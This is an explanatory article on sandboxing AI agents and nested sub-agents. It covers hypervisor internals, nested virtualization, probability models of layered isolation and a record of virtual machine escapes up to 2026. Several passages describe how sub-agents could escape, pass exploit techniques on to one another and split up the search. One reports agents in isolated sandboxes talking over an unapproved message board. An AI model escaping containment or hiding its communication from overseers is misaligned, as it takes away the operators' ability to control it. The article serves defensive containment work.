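# What virtual machine escapes teach about containing nested AI processes

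## Virtual machines, containers and agents that start other agents

A virtual machine is a computer made of software. It gives programs a processor, memory, a disk and a network card, much as a physical machine does. Engineers call the physical machine and its controlling software the host, and each virtual machine running on it a guest. According to MIT's course notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025), IBM used virtual machines in the 1960s to share expensive computers, VMware revived them for x86 hardware in the 1990s, and cloud companies adopted them widely in the 2000s. The cloud business depends on keeping guests isolated, because strangers rent space on the same hardware. In an escape, code in a guest gains unauthorized access to the host or to another guest.

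AI agents, a newer kind of tenant, are programs through which a language model runs commands on a computer. Developers usually put that computer inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code in it can reach, because no person reads every command before it runs. Agents now also start other agents, called sub-agents, and some of these open sandboxes of their own. The sandboxes are then nested, and code that the outer ones are meant to contain may have set up the inner ones. How much protection the nested layers give depends on which software enforces each one.

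### How a guest runs on a real processor

A hypervisor is the software that runs guests and keeps them apart. Guest and host normally use the same instruction set, so most guest instructions can run directly on the processor, which is faster than imitating them in software. Intel and AMD processors support this with a root mode for the host and a non-root mode for the guest.

A program in a guest might add some numbers and save the result to disk. The additions run directly on the processor at full speed. To save the file, the program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The processor jumps to the guest's own kernel, still in non-root mode, without involving the host. The guest kernel's disk driver then writes to the control port of a disk that does not physically exist. This makes the processor stop the guest, save its state in a block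 of memory that Intel calls the virtual machine control structure, load the host's state and continue in the hypervisor. This switch is called a VM exit. The hypervisor looks up the reason for the exit, has the request carried out, and resumes the guest where it stopped. A few other instructions also cause exits. One is CPUID, which reports the processor's features. The hypervisor handles that instruction itself.

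Page tables confine the guest to its own memory. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into locations in memory, and a guest's addresses pass through two of them. The guest kernel controls the first, which maps to what the guest treats as physical memory. The hypervisor controls the second, Intel's extended page table, which maps from there to real memory and lists only memory that belongs to this guest. The hypervisor can let the guest rewrite the first table freely because the guest can neither see nor change the second. Using an address with no entry in the second table causes an exit. According to the MIT notes, "if the host configures things properly, the guest cannot escape," but the software that does the configuring can have bugs.

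KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, handles memory and processors with the hardware's help and leaves input and output to a program on the host, as Linux Journal's *Linux KVM as a Learning Tool* explains. This program, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), provides the virtual machine's devices. It also uses KVM's interface, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*, to create the virtual machine and its virtual processors and run the guest's code. When the disk driver in the example causes an exit, KVM passes the request to the VMM, which typically writes to an ordinary file on the host. QEMU is the best-known VMM for KVM. Use of the term "VMM" varies. *A Survey of Security Issues in Hardware Virtualization* (Pék, Buttyán and Bencsáth, 2013) treats the VMM as a component of the hypervisor, but with KVM the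 two are separate pieces of software.

*How kvm does security* (Avi Kivity, 2008), a KVM developer's account, explains why the division between the KVM module and QEMU matters for security. The KVM module has full access to the machine, so a guest that breaches it could take over the host and every other guest. QEMU is much larger but easier to contain because it runs as a process. An administrator can run each guest's QEMU under its own unprivileged user and add further access controls. Kivity thought the most critical piece was probably the code in KVM that emulates x86 instructions, which was then about 2,000 lines.

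### What stands between untrusted code and the host kernel

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. Linux limits which files, processes and network addresses they can name, caps the memory and processor time they use, and can filter their system calls. The calls that are allowed still go to the host's own kernel. Linux has roughly 350 system calls, and Docker, the most familiar container software, blocks 44 of them by the MIT count. The developers of gVisor, a sandbox that works differently, describe code running this way as "only one system call away from host compromise."

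gVisor puts a second kernel in the way. Its central program, the Sentry, is a fresh implementation of the Linux system calls in the Go language, and it runs on the host as a restricted process. If a sandboxed program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and the host kernel never hears of it. If the program waits for data from another process in the sandbox, the Sentry may make a host call to do the waiting, but it chooses that call and its arguments. An attacker would need a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host kernel.

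A microVM keeps the hardware boundary of a virtual machine but drops most of the devices. A full virtual machine has the whole range of devices and can run almost any operating system. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presents the VMM that Amazon Web Services built to run microVMs. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of Rust, while QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). It has no BIOS, USB, display or sound, which short-lived cloud programs do not need. One server can start up to 150 microVMs a second.

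| Sandbox | What an attacker inside must defeat to control the host | System calls that reach the host kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel | About 300 |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host kernel | 53 to 68, from the Sentry |
| Firecracker microVM | KVM; or Firecracker, then the host kernel | 36, from Firecracker |
| Full virtual machine | KVM; or QEMU, then whatever confines QEMU | Depends on how the operator confines QEMU |

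The middle column leaves out the guest kernel because an agent often has administrator rights inside its virtual machine, so the guest kernel is no obstacle.

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) places these designs on a spectrum by how much work each moves from the host kernel into the guest. The counts in the last column are only a rough guide to exposure. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that code in the host kernel that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that a bug there is just as dangerous.

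### Virtual machines inside virtual machines

Nested virtualization lets a guest run its own virtual machines. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Running nested guests with KVM*, L0 is the host's hypervisor, L1 is a guest that acts as a hypervisor, and L2 is that guest's own guest. Linux has enabled nested virtualization by default on Intel and AMD machines since version 4.20, though distributions can override this.

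Cloud costs drive much of the use of nested virtualization. Kata Containers gives each container its own microVM, which must run either on a whole physical machine or inside another virtual machine. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Janus*, a paper from Ant Group, Alibaba Cloud and their university partners, that physical machines start so slowly that a platform must keep a pool of them partly idle. Platforms therefore rent virtual machines and run the microVMs inside them.

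Suppose a company rents a cloud virtual machine (L1) and starts a microVM on it (L2), where an agent's command writes a file. The L2 disk driver writes to a device port, as before. L1 supplies that disk, so one would expect control to pass to L1. It passes to L0, because Intel and AMD processors have only a single hypervisor mode. Ben-Yehuda, Day and colleagues (2010), in *The Turtles Project*, the IBM work behind nesting on Intel processors in KVM, trace what happens next:

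1. L0 checks whether L1 registered an interest in this kind of event. It did, so L0 copies the details into the control structure that L1 keeps for L2, and resumes L1. To the code in L1, the exit appears to have come straight from L2.
2. L1 handles the request. Its handler uses privileged instructions that work only in root mode, and each of them causes another exit to L0, which imitates the instruction's effect.
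3. L1 executes the instruction that resumes its guest. That too exits to L0, which restarts L2 on L1's behalf.

In their measurements, one port access by L2 led to 31 further exits on average, and one CPUID instruction led to 13. The handler took about 12,000 processor cycles when L0 ran it and 183,000 when L1 did. Newer Intel processors have features that reduce this overhead.

The processor never loads the control structure that L1 writes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nested VMX* names three structures: vmcs01, with which L0 runs L1; vmcs12, in which L1 describes L2; and vmcs02, which L0 builds to run L2. An L2 memory address needs three translations but the hardware performs only two, so L0 similarly merges its own translation table with L1's and intercepts every change that L1 makes to its table.

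Every exit from L2 arrives in L0 first, so L1 does not form a wall between them, although a drawing of nested boxes suggests that it does. L0 also has to interpret structures that an untrusted L1 filled in, using code that a host without nesting never exposes. IBM's System z hardware, by contrast, supports several levels, so each hypervisor handles the exits of the guests directly above it. Lai and colleagues describe PVM, a software method that switches between L1 and L2 without involving L0. Their own design, Janus, combines such switching with memory translation in L0. Work on speed can also move the boundary between L1 and L0. In *Accelerating Nested Virtualization with HyperTurtle*, Ben Zur, Krebs and colleagues avoid slow switches by having L0 execute small programs that L1 supplies.

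### An agent as a set of running processes

An agent runs as a loop. A program, often called a harness, sends text to a language model and gets text back. If the reply contains a tool request, such as a shell command, the harness has the command run, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. gVisor's developers describe a shift from models that only produced code to agents that install dependencies, run the code, read the test results and debug, and an agent needs a machine to do these things.

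A sub-agent is a second loop that an agent starts to do part of its task, with its own instructions and conversation history. It can be just another thread in the same harness, calling the same model and running commands in the same directory. It gets its own sandbox only if someone built the system that way.

The model usually runs on a different machine from the agent's commands. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, sit on a server with graphics processors, which the harness reaches over a network. Isolating the commands is therefore a separate task from isolating the weights, which requires protecting that server. If a command breaks out of its sandbox, the attacker's code reaches a new machine, but the weights remain on their server, and the agent's loop still stops if the server's operator refuses its calls.

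Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, built a small example on one rented virtual machine. Three agents run in three gVisor sandboxes. A fourth sandbox holds the model server, and a fifth holds a chat server through which the agents talk. One agent also has a separate sandbox for executing code, with Docker installed so that the agent can start containers inside it. The sandboxes separate the agents from the model's weights, but code that escaped from any sandbox to the underlying virtual machine could read the disk volume where the weights are stored.

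### Five ways to arrange agents and sub-agents

Most systems use one of these arrangements or a mixture of them.

- *A shared sandbox.* The agent and its sub-agents run commands in the same place, with the same files. One wall surrounds them all and nothing separates them from each other.
- *Sibling sandboxes opened by a trusted broker.* The agent sends a request to a service outside its sandbox, and the service opens a new sandbox beside the old one. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* documents parts suited to this on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. The cluster's interface creates each sandbox, gVisor or Kata isolates it, and a single router can carry the traffic for all of them. The depth stays at one layer, but every sandbox now depends on the broker and the router.
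- *A container inside a virtual machine.* The agent has a virtual machine and starts containers in it for its sub-agents. Code that escapes from a container arrives in the virtual machine's kernel, with the hypervisor still ahead of it. This needs no nested virtualization, and neither does gVisor in its default mode.
- *A virtual machine inside a virtual machine.* Each sub-agent has its own kernel at L2, and the host has to support the nesting, unless L1 does the work in software.
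- *Separate physical machines.* The agents share no kernel, hypervisor, processor or memory. The network still connects them, along with any service that both can contact. This is the most expensive choice and the slowest to start.

### What an isolation layer may promise

A sandbox may serve up to three purposes, with different mechanisms for them, so it is imprecise to say only that it "held" or "failed".

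Host integrity means that code inside a virtual machine or container cannot alter or control the machine outside. VM exits, page tables and system-call filters all help protect host integrity, and an escape breaks it.

Secrecy between guests means that one guest cannot learn another's data. Secrecy can fail even when the host's integrity is intact, because guests on one machine share caches and other parts of the processor, and the timing of those parts can reveal information through what is called a side channel. Pék and colleagues list information flow between customers on the same host among the problems specific to virtualization. gVisor's developers leave protection against hardware side channels to the host kernel and the hardware.

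Limits on communication determine which systems and which other agents the code may contact. An operator sets these limits in network rules, not through page tables or a second kernel. gVisor's developers warn that an attacker need not break out of a container if a vulnerable service is reachable from inside. Agents make strict limits hard to keep. A sub-agent has to report to its parent, its harness has to reach the model server, and its commands often need a package mirror, a server that supplies software libraries. The mirror is a shared service, meaning a service outside the sandbox that sandboxed code may contact. Shared services are paths between sandboxes as well as out of them. In Perot and Chen's demonstration, one agent took a screenshot that its chat window could not display, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting site and replied with the link. gVisor kept the host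 intact throughout, and the file left the machine over a connection that the operators allowed.

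## What extra layers add in theory for agents and sub-agents

Suppose an agent's commands run in an inner layer of isolation that sits inside an outer one. Over some period, an attacker has a chance p1 of getting through the inner layer and, from there, a chance p2 of getting through the outer one. If success against one layer makes success against the other neither more nor less likely, the layers fail independently, and the chance of getting through both is

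p1 · p2

With p1 = p2 = 0.01, this is 0.0001. The second layer has made an escape a hundred times less likely.

Now suppose that a single flaw could open both layers at once, and that the attacker has a chance c of finding one. Otherwise the attacker must defeat the layers separately. The total becomes

c + (1 − c) · p1 · p2

For c = 0.002, the chance of an escape rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0021, and nearly all of that comes from the shared flaw. Adding a third layer with the same flaw would lower the chance only to about 0.0020, and making both existing layers ten times stronger would lower it no further. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones are scarce. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark.

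Two layers can share a flaw in many ways. The host and guest hypervisors may both be KVM, in which case a bug in one is probably also in the other. Both layers may rely on the same processor, or an administrator may protect both with the same password.

The dependence can also be milder than a flaw that opens everything. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe it with a formula from research on reliability. For a particular attack x, let θA(x) be the chance that defence A fails to stop it, and θB(x) the chance that defence B fails. Averaging over all the attacks that might come next gives overall failure chances QA and QB. If the two defences fail independently on any one particular attack, the chance that both fail on the next, unknown attack is

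QA · QB + cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to be weak against the same attacks, and negative when each is strong where the other is weak. For example, if two kinds of attack are equally common, and A and B each stop every attack of one kind but miss 2% of the other, each defence fails 1% of the time overall. If they are weak against the same kind, both fail 0.02% of the time, twice the rate under full independence, but if they are weak against different kinds, they never fail together.

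Independence between layers is therefore not the best possible result, and the two strongest sandboxes may not make the strongest pair. Littlewood and Strigini use "tailored diversity" to mean choosing each layer to be especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others.

Some security engineers object to putting probabilities on attacks because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the owner of a system still does not know when the next new attack will come or which hole it will use, so probability can express how strongly the owner believes the attack will succeed. They value the method for conclusions that hold over a wide range of estimates, such as the limit that c places on the benefit of depth, and do not expect the estimates themselves to be accurate.

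### Do different programs fail in different places?

Building each layer from different software is the obvious way to reduce c. How well this works depends on how often programs written by different people fail on the same input. The best evidence comes from N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers hoped to copy the success of duplicated hardware, whose parts wear out at different times, but software fails because of human mistakes, and two people can make the same mistake.

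*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with one another. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out faults that many programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked every output against that of a separate, heavily tested program.

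Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

The shared mistakes appeared in programs from both universities, so they did not come from a common classroom. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the students' understanding of mathematics, not to the specification. The students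 also gave "surprisingly similar" answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment had used a casual development process and too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six versions, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these were identical.

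*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, from around 1990, argues that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. UCLA had not published a test of whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A NASA group that included one of the critics had since run such a test on 20 programs, developed much as UCLA's had been, and had also rejected independence. The reply is strong on the narrow question of statistical independence, but it leaves open whether better development methods would make coinciding failures less common. Knight and Leveson said that only controlled experiments could settle that.

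They also never claimed that using several versions was useless. In their data, a single program failed on about 0.0007 of inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 0.00004, a roughly seventeenfold improvement. The improvement would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently, since the published failure counts imply a rate nearer 0.000001 in that case. Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, likewise concluded that all the empirical evidence shows some protection against common failures.

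The same pattern holds for programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents, using five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages and with several agent programs. They drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent program whose accepted versions all ran without a failure.

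Voting among three of these versions cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one very poor version, which failed 10,469 times. Voting got rid of outliers like that, but it did not help when two of the three versions shared the circle mistake, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. The shared mistake limited how far voting could reduce failures, much as c limits how far layers of isolation can.

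Failures overlap more when a single model writes every version. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested solutions from twelve models to 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five versions achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written the whole group.

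These experiments are only indirect evidence about sandboxes. In each comparison, the versions did the same job on the same inputs, which were either random or part of a test suite. An attacker picks inputs to cause harm, which should make shared weaknesses matter more. But stacked layers often do quite different jobs. gVisor's Sentry imitates Linux system calls while a hypervisor manages virtual processors and memory, so an input that breaks the Sentry would usually not affect the hypervisor. The experiments therefore apply most directly to two hypervisors, whose programmers all worked from the same processor manuals and faced the same difficult passages. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can confirm that versions fail independently when failures are extremely rare, so testing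 alone cannot show that very reliable layers do.

### When the inner layer weakens the outer one

Nested virtualization weakens the outer layer, because L0 must expose code that an ordinary guest never uses. Flaws in that code have let guests attack KVM hosts, as a later section describes. If this exposure adds s to the chance of a breach, the outer layer fails with probability p2 + s, rather than the p2 assumed so far.

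Whether the inner virtual machine is worth this cost depends on who controls L1.

If a trusted operator runs L1 and the agent is confined to L2, the agent must break into L1 before it can attack L0 from there. Adding the inner machine changes the chance of reaching the host from p2 to p1 · (p2 + s). With p1 = p2 = 0.01 and s = 0.005, the chance falls from 0.01 to 0.00015. In this simple model, with the same p1, s would have to be more than 99 times as large as p2 for the inner machine to increase the chance of reaching the host.

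An agent that controls L1 does not have to break out of L2, because it decides whether L2 exists. Its chance of reaching the host rises from p2 to p2 + s, or from 0.01 to 0.015 with the same numbers. A diagram would show one box inside another in both cases, but here the inner box protects only against whatever the agent chooses to put in it. The agent can still use it to contain a sub-agent or a suspicious program, but the host's owner takes on the extra risk without any benefit.

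An agent can also gain control of L1 without anyone intending it. An agent with administrator rights on L1 controls it, even if a person installed the hypervisor. So does an agent that can instruct L1's management software to start virtual machines with any settings.

### Why L0 works for every level

The formula for a trusted L1 slightly overstates the protection because it assumes that code in L2 can attack L0 only after taking over L1. On Intel and AMD processors, every exit from L2 goes to L0 first, which gives L2 a direct route to L0's code. In the Turtles paper, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues explain that L0 handles some of these exits entirely by itself, without notifying L1, including interrupts from real devices and any event that L0 is set to intercept but L1 is not.

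When L0 builds the control structure that runs L2, it must combine L1's settings for L2 with its own rules for L1. If L1's settings tell the processor to stop L2 on a certain event, L0 must include that stop even when it doesn't need it, because L1 would otherwise lose control of its guest. L0 also has to carry over any interrupts that L1 is delivering to L2, and translate the identification numbers that L1 assigns to its virtual processors, since another hypervisor on the machine may be using the same numbers.

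L0 also merges its own page table with L1's. The merged table starts out empty, and L0 fills it in as L2 uses new addresses. The IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, also supports only one level of translation, so L0 has to merge a second pair of tables if L2 is to use a physical device directly.

An error in any of these steps could give a guest access that one of the hypervisors meant to deny. The steps also take time. When Ben-Yehuda and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel in a virtual machine, L0 used 2.28% of the processor cycles with one level of virtualization and 5.17% with two. The increase shows how much more L0's code runs with a second level, though running time is only a rough sign of risk.

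Every added level still depends on L0. In the Turtles design, L1 can imitate virtualization hardware for L2 just as L0 does for L1, so L2 can run an L3, and so on. Each level adds another boundary around the innermost guest, but an event in L3 still goes to L0 first, and all the boundaries depend on L0 passing it to the right level.

The direct route has the same effect on the formula as a shared flaw. If code in L2 has a chance d of breaking L0 without going through L1, the total chance of breaking L0 is d + (1 − d) · p1 · (p2 + s). Setting d at 0.001 raises the earlier result from 0.00015 to about 0.00115. A trusted L1 is still worthwhile, but it now reduces the single-layer risk of 0.01 about ninefold instead of nearly seventyfold.

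These details still matter because, according to IBM Research, the Turtles work became the foundation of nested virtualization in KVM. *Xen-Blanket* describes a second hypervisor that runs as an ordinary guest on existing clouds, without nesting support from the provider's hypervisor. Its users still have to trust the software that replaces the missing support, but a flaw in that software affects their own virtual machine before it affects the host.

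### Many sub-agents and one flaw

A system that starts hundreds of sub-agents gives an attacker hundreds of attempts. If each sub-agent has a chance p of escaping, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.0001, this is about 1% with 100 sub-agents and 9.5% with 1,000.

Sub-agents on the same platform all face the same software, though, so their chances of escaping are linked. Suppose a usable flaw exists with probability 0.002, and any one sub-agent would find it 5% of the time. A single sub-agent again escapes with probability 0.0001. Among 100 sub-agents, at least one will almost certainly find the flaw if it exists, so the chance of any escape is just under 0.002, lower than the 1% from the formula for independent attempts. The consequences are worse, however, because the same flaw works for the other 99. If the finder passes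 it on and they all use it, all 100 escape, which raises the expected number of escapes to about 0.2, compared with 0.01 for independent attempts.

Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini point out that the time until a human attacker first finds a hole is uncertain, but attackers may then use it intensively until someone fixes it. Sub-agents are well placed to do the same, because most of them have to report to a parent and can include a technique in the report as easily as a result. They may not even need an official channel. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated sandboxes communicated over a message board that nobody had approved.

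The 5% figure also assumes that the sub-agents search independently. Copies of one model with similar instructions would probably make many of the same attempts. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by the same model were highly similar, although they studied ordinary programming and not attacks. An operator could not safely count on this overlap, because sub-agents that share notes can divide up the search.

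Adding more layers does little to protect against a flaw that every sandbox shares. Faster patching gives agents less time to exploit the flaw, and limits on communication make it harder for them to tell other agents about it.

### The five arrangements compared

The table applies these formulas to the arrangements from the previous section. It leaves out c, which adds to the risk where one layer sits inside another, and d, which adds to it for nested virtual machines. The letter b stands for the chance that a sub-agent takes control of the broker.

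| Arrangement | Chance that a sub-agent reaches the host | What separates it from other sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sandbox | p2 | Nothing |
| Sibling sandboxes from a broker | About p2 + b | The sandboxes, the broker and the router |
| Container in a virtual machine | p1 · p2, or p2 if it controls the virtual machine | The container |
| Virtual machine in a virtual machine | p1 · (p2 + s), or p2 + s if it controls L1 | The inner virtual machine |
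| Separate physical machines | p2, for its own machine only | The network and any shared services |

In a shared sandbox, each new sub-agent adds possible attempts to escape through the same boundary. It can also read or change the other sub-agents' work, so one that follows a malicious instruction in a web page may corrupt the results of all of them. The operator can still keep valuable things outside the sandbox. Perot and Chen recommend doing this with an agent's credentials and with the policy engine, the program that decides which actions to allow. They cite the agent IronClaw, which keeps its access keys outside the sandbox and adds them to requests only as the requests leave.

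With sibling sandboxes, no agent controls another's isolation, but the strength of that isolation depends on a setting. According to Agent Sandbox, its sandboxes are by default ordinary containers that share the host machine's kernel, so one kernel flaw could expose every sandbox on that machine. Changing one field in a sandbox's description runs it under gVisor or Kata instead, as Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* describes.

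An operator could run half of the sub-agents under gVisor and half under Kata. A flaw in gVisor's Sentry would then free at most half of them. But attackers would have two kinds of sandbox to target, and a group of cooperating sub-agents needs to escape only one. Mixing the two therefore makes a mass escape less likely but a single escape more likely. This is worthwhile only if the operator can tolerate one escaped sub-agent much better than a hundred.

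All the sandboxes share a router that directs each request using a label on it. A routing mistake could send one user's request to another user's sandbox even if every sandbox's isolation held.

Kata also reintroduces nesting. As IBM Research points out, the machines in a Kubernetes cluster are usually virtual machines already, so a Kata sandbox on one of them runs at L2. Agent Sandbox's instructions include checking that the user's organization allows nested virtual machines on Google's cloud, and choosing a type of virtual machine that supports nesting on Microsoft's Azure. Nesting favours the company that runs the cluster, because the company controls L1, the agents do not, and the inner wall makes an escape to the host much less likely. But the cloud provider has rented L1 to a customer it has no particular reason to trust. If that customer is hostile, the provider's risk is p2 + s, so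 nesting can make the customer safer while making the provider and everyone else on the host less safe.

A container inside a virtual machine adds a layer without requiring extra code in the hypervisor. However, it adds no protection against an agent that manages the containers itself, as in part of Perot and Chen's demonstration, where gVisor takes the place of the virtual machine. One agent, Hermes, runs its commands in Docker containers inside a separate gVisor sandbox and has a direct connection to the Docker software that creates them. The containers may restrain a program that Hermes runs, but Hermes itself can ask Docker for a container with more privileges, so the host relies on gVisor for protection from Hermes.

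Docker works inside gVisor only with raw network access switched on, and Hermes could reach Docker only after Perot and Chen also allowed a communication socket to pass between the two sandboxes. They did not give each of Hermes's commands its own gVisor sandbox because, they write, gVisor is still relatively difficult to build into existing software. The commands therefore share one sandbox, and a flaw in its Sentry would affect all of them.

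For virtual machines inside virtual machines, the formulas suggest that a trusted broker should start the inner machines and that the agent should not have access to nested virtualization. An agent that needs a new virtual machine can ask the broker for one. Some tasks, such as testing an operating system, require the agent to run its own hypervisor. For these, the host's owner can use a software method like Xen-Blanket's or give the agent a physical machine.

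Putting agents on separate physical machines removes the shared hypervisor and processor, but the machines can still have the same flaws. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the Internet's root name servers, thirteen services at different sites that help computers find one another's addresses. Distance protects them well against fires and floods, and if each has its own password, an attacker has to guess thirteen passwords to enter them all. But if all thirteen ran software with the same hidden defect, an attacker who found it could enter every one with little extra effort. Separate machines running agents have the same weakness if they run the same software and the agents can reach them over the network.

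## Virtual machine escapes on record, 2007 to 2026

The formulas above use p2, the chance that an attacker gets from a virtual machine to its host, but nobody has measured it. The nearest substitute is the public record of escapes and security advisories since 2007. This evidence is observational and contains only what people found and decided to publish, in the products they decided to examine. A hypervisor with many known flaws may be badly written, or it may have attracted more attention. Individual cases are more informative than totals, because each shows which component failed and what the attacker needed beforehand.

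### Escapes through virtual devices

In 2009 Kostya Kortchinsky of the security company Immunity demonstrated Cloudburst, an escape through the virtual graphics card in VMware's products. A 2013 review on the security blog Insinuator traces it to missing access control in a 3D graphics driver. The flaw let an attacker who could already run code in the guest run code on the host. VMware had released a fix in April 2009.

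VENOM, which the security company CrowdStrike disclosed in May 2015, was a buffer overflow in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller. QEMU could write past the end of the memory it had reserved for some data. A guest administrator could use this flaw to crash the QEMU process on the host and possibly to run code there. The faulty code dated from 2004, and patches came out with the disclosure.

Accounts differ on how exposed clouds were to VENOM. *Breaking Turtles All the Way Down* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) places it among the escapes with strict preconditions, since a cloud provider would have to support a decade-old kind of drive. But CrowdStrike reported that many products attached the virtual drive to new machines by default, and that in Xen and QEMU a separate bug let a guest reach the drive's controller even after an administrator had removed the drive.

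The paper itself describes the first public escape from ESXi, the VMware hypervisor that companies run directly on their servers. The escape relied on two flaws in a virtual network card, listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2018-6981 and CVE-2018-6982. In both, the card's code used memory before putting anything in it. The attacker needed control of the guest's kernel and gained control of the host that lasted through a restart. VMware recommends this network card as the default, so a guest was much more likely to have it than a floppy drive. VMware fixed both flaws in November 2018.

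After taking over the network card, Zhao and colleagues still had to escape a sandbox. ESXi imitates most devices in an ordinary process on the host, and since version 6.5 it has confined that process with lists of permitted system calls, connections and files. They escaped through a mistake in these rules. As the theory predicts, the extra layer made the attack longer and harder to build, but a single capable team could still complete it.

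Attackers also appear to have escaped virtual machines outside the laboratory. On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, VMware's owner, published fixes for three flaws that Microsoft had reported, and said it had information suggesting that attackers had already used them. One was a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations, in a communication channel between guest and host. It let a guest administrator run code in the host process that serves the virtual machine. Another let code in that process write to the ESXi kernel and so escape its sandbox. The third leaked the process's memory through the folder-sharing feature. Broadcom offered no workaround, and its advisory did not identify the attackers or the victims.

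All of these attacks except Cloudburst required high privileges inside the guest. Cloud customers normally have those privileges, and AI agents often do too.

### Flaws in the host kernel and the hypervisor

The best-known escapes of 2026 did not go through QEMU or its VMware equivalent. In June, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), a race condition in KVM on Arm processors that leaves KVM using memory it has already released. The flaw is in the code that imitates part of the interrupt controller, the component that tells a processor when a device needs attention. *How to defend ARM64 cloud infrastructure from ITScape* (Simmons, 2026) explains that an attacker who controls the guest's kernel can gain full control of the host because this code runs inside the host's kernel and not in a QEMU process. Avi Kivity had pointed out this danger in 2008.

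ITScape affected kernels from April 2024 until the fix of 5 June 2026. The CVE record on CIRCL (2026) lists a kernel package in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 as affected and the corresponding package in version 8 as unaffected. Simmons expected more flaws of the same kind in this code. In August the Linux developers published another, also from Kim. OSV's *CVE-2026-72288* (2026) lists it as a race in the same interrupt controller, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

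PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), which became public on 15 October, is a flaw in the host's Linux networking code, which failed to check some of the information that accompanies a guest's packets. Exploiting it required neither nested virtualization nor a flaw in KVM or Firecracker. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it in a contest to break the sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM directly on physical Amazon servers.

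The evidence for its effects varies in strength. Vercel confirmed that a guest could read the host's memory on its production system, about 32 bytes at a time, any number of times. Yibelo crashed hosts and took control of them only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. His November follow-up, *Firecracker VM Escape*, reports full control of a host running Firecracker. Vercel said nobody in the contest had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data.

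PwnEscape lets an attacker escape from a microVM to its host, bypassing both KVM and Firecracker. A guest with a network connection sends packets, which the host's kernel processes as part of its normal work. Firecracker's small codebase and few permitted system calls offered no protection, because Firecracker only had to pass the packets along as intended. Vercel pointed out that almost every large cloud separates its customers using the same layer of the Linux kernel. A nested design with Linux at both levels contains this code twice, so a flaw in it adds to c, the chance of a shared flaw.

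The published fix is incomplete. It adds a check at five places in the networking code, but the kernel maintainers call it "a defence in depth measure" and say that a fuller check on incoming packets needs more work (reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999*, 2026).

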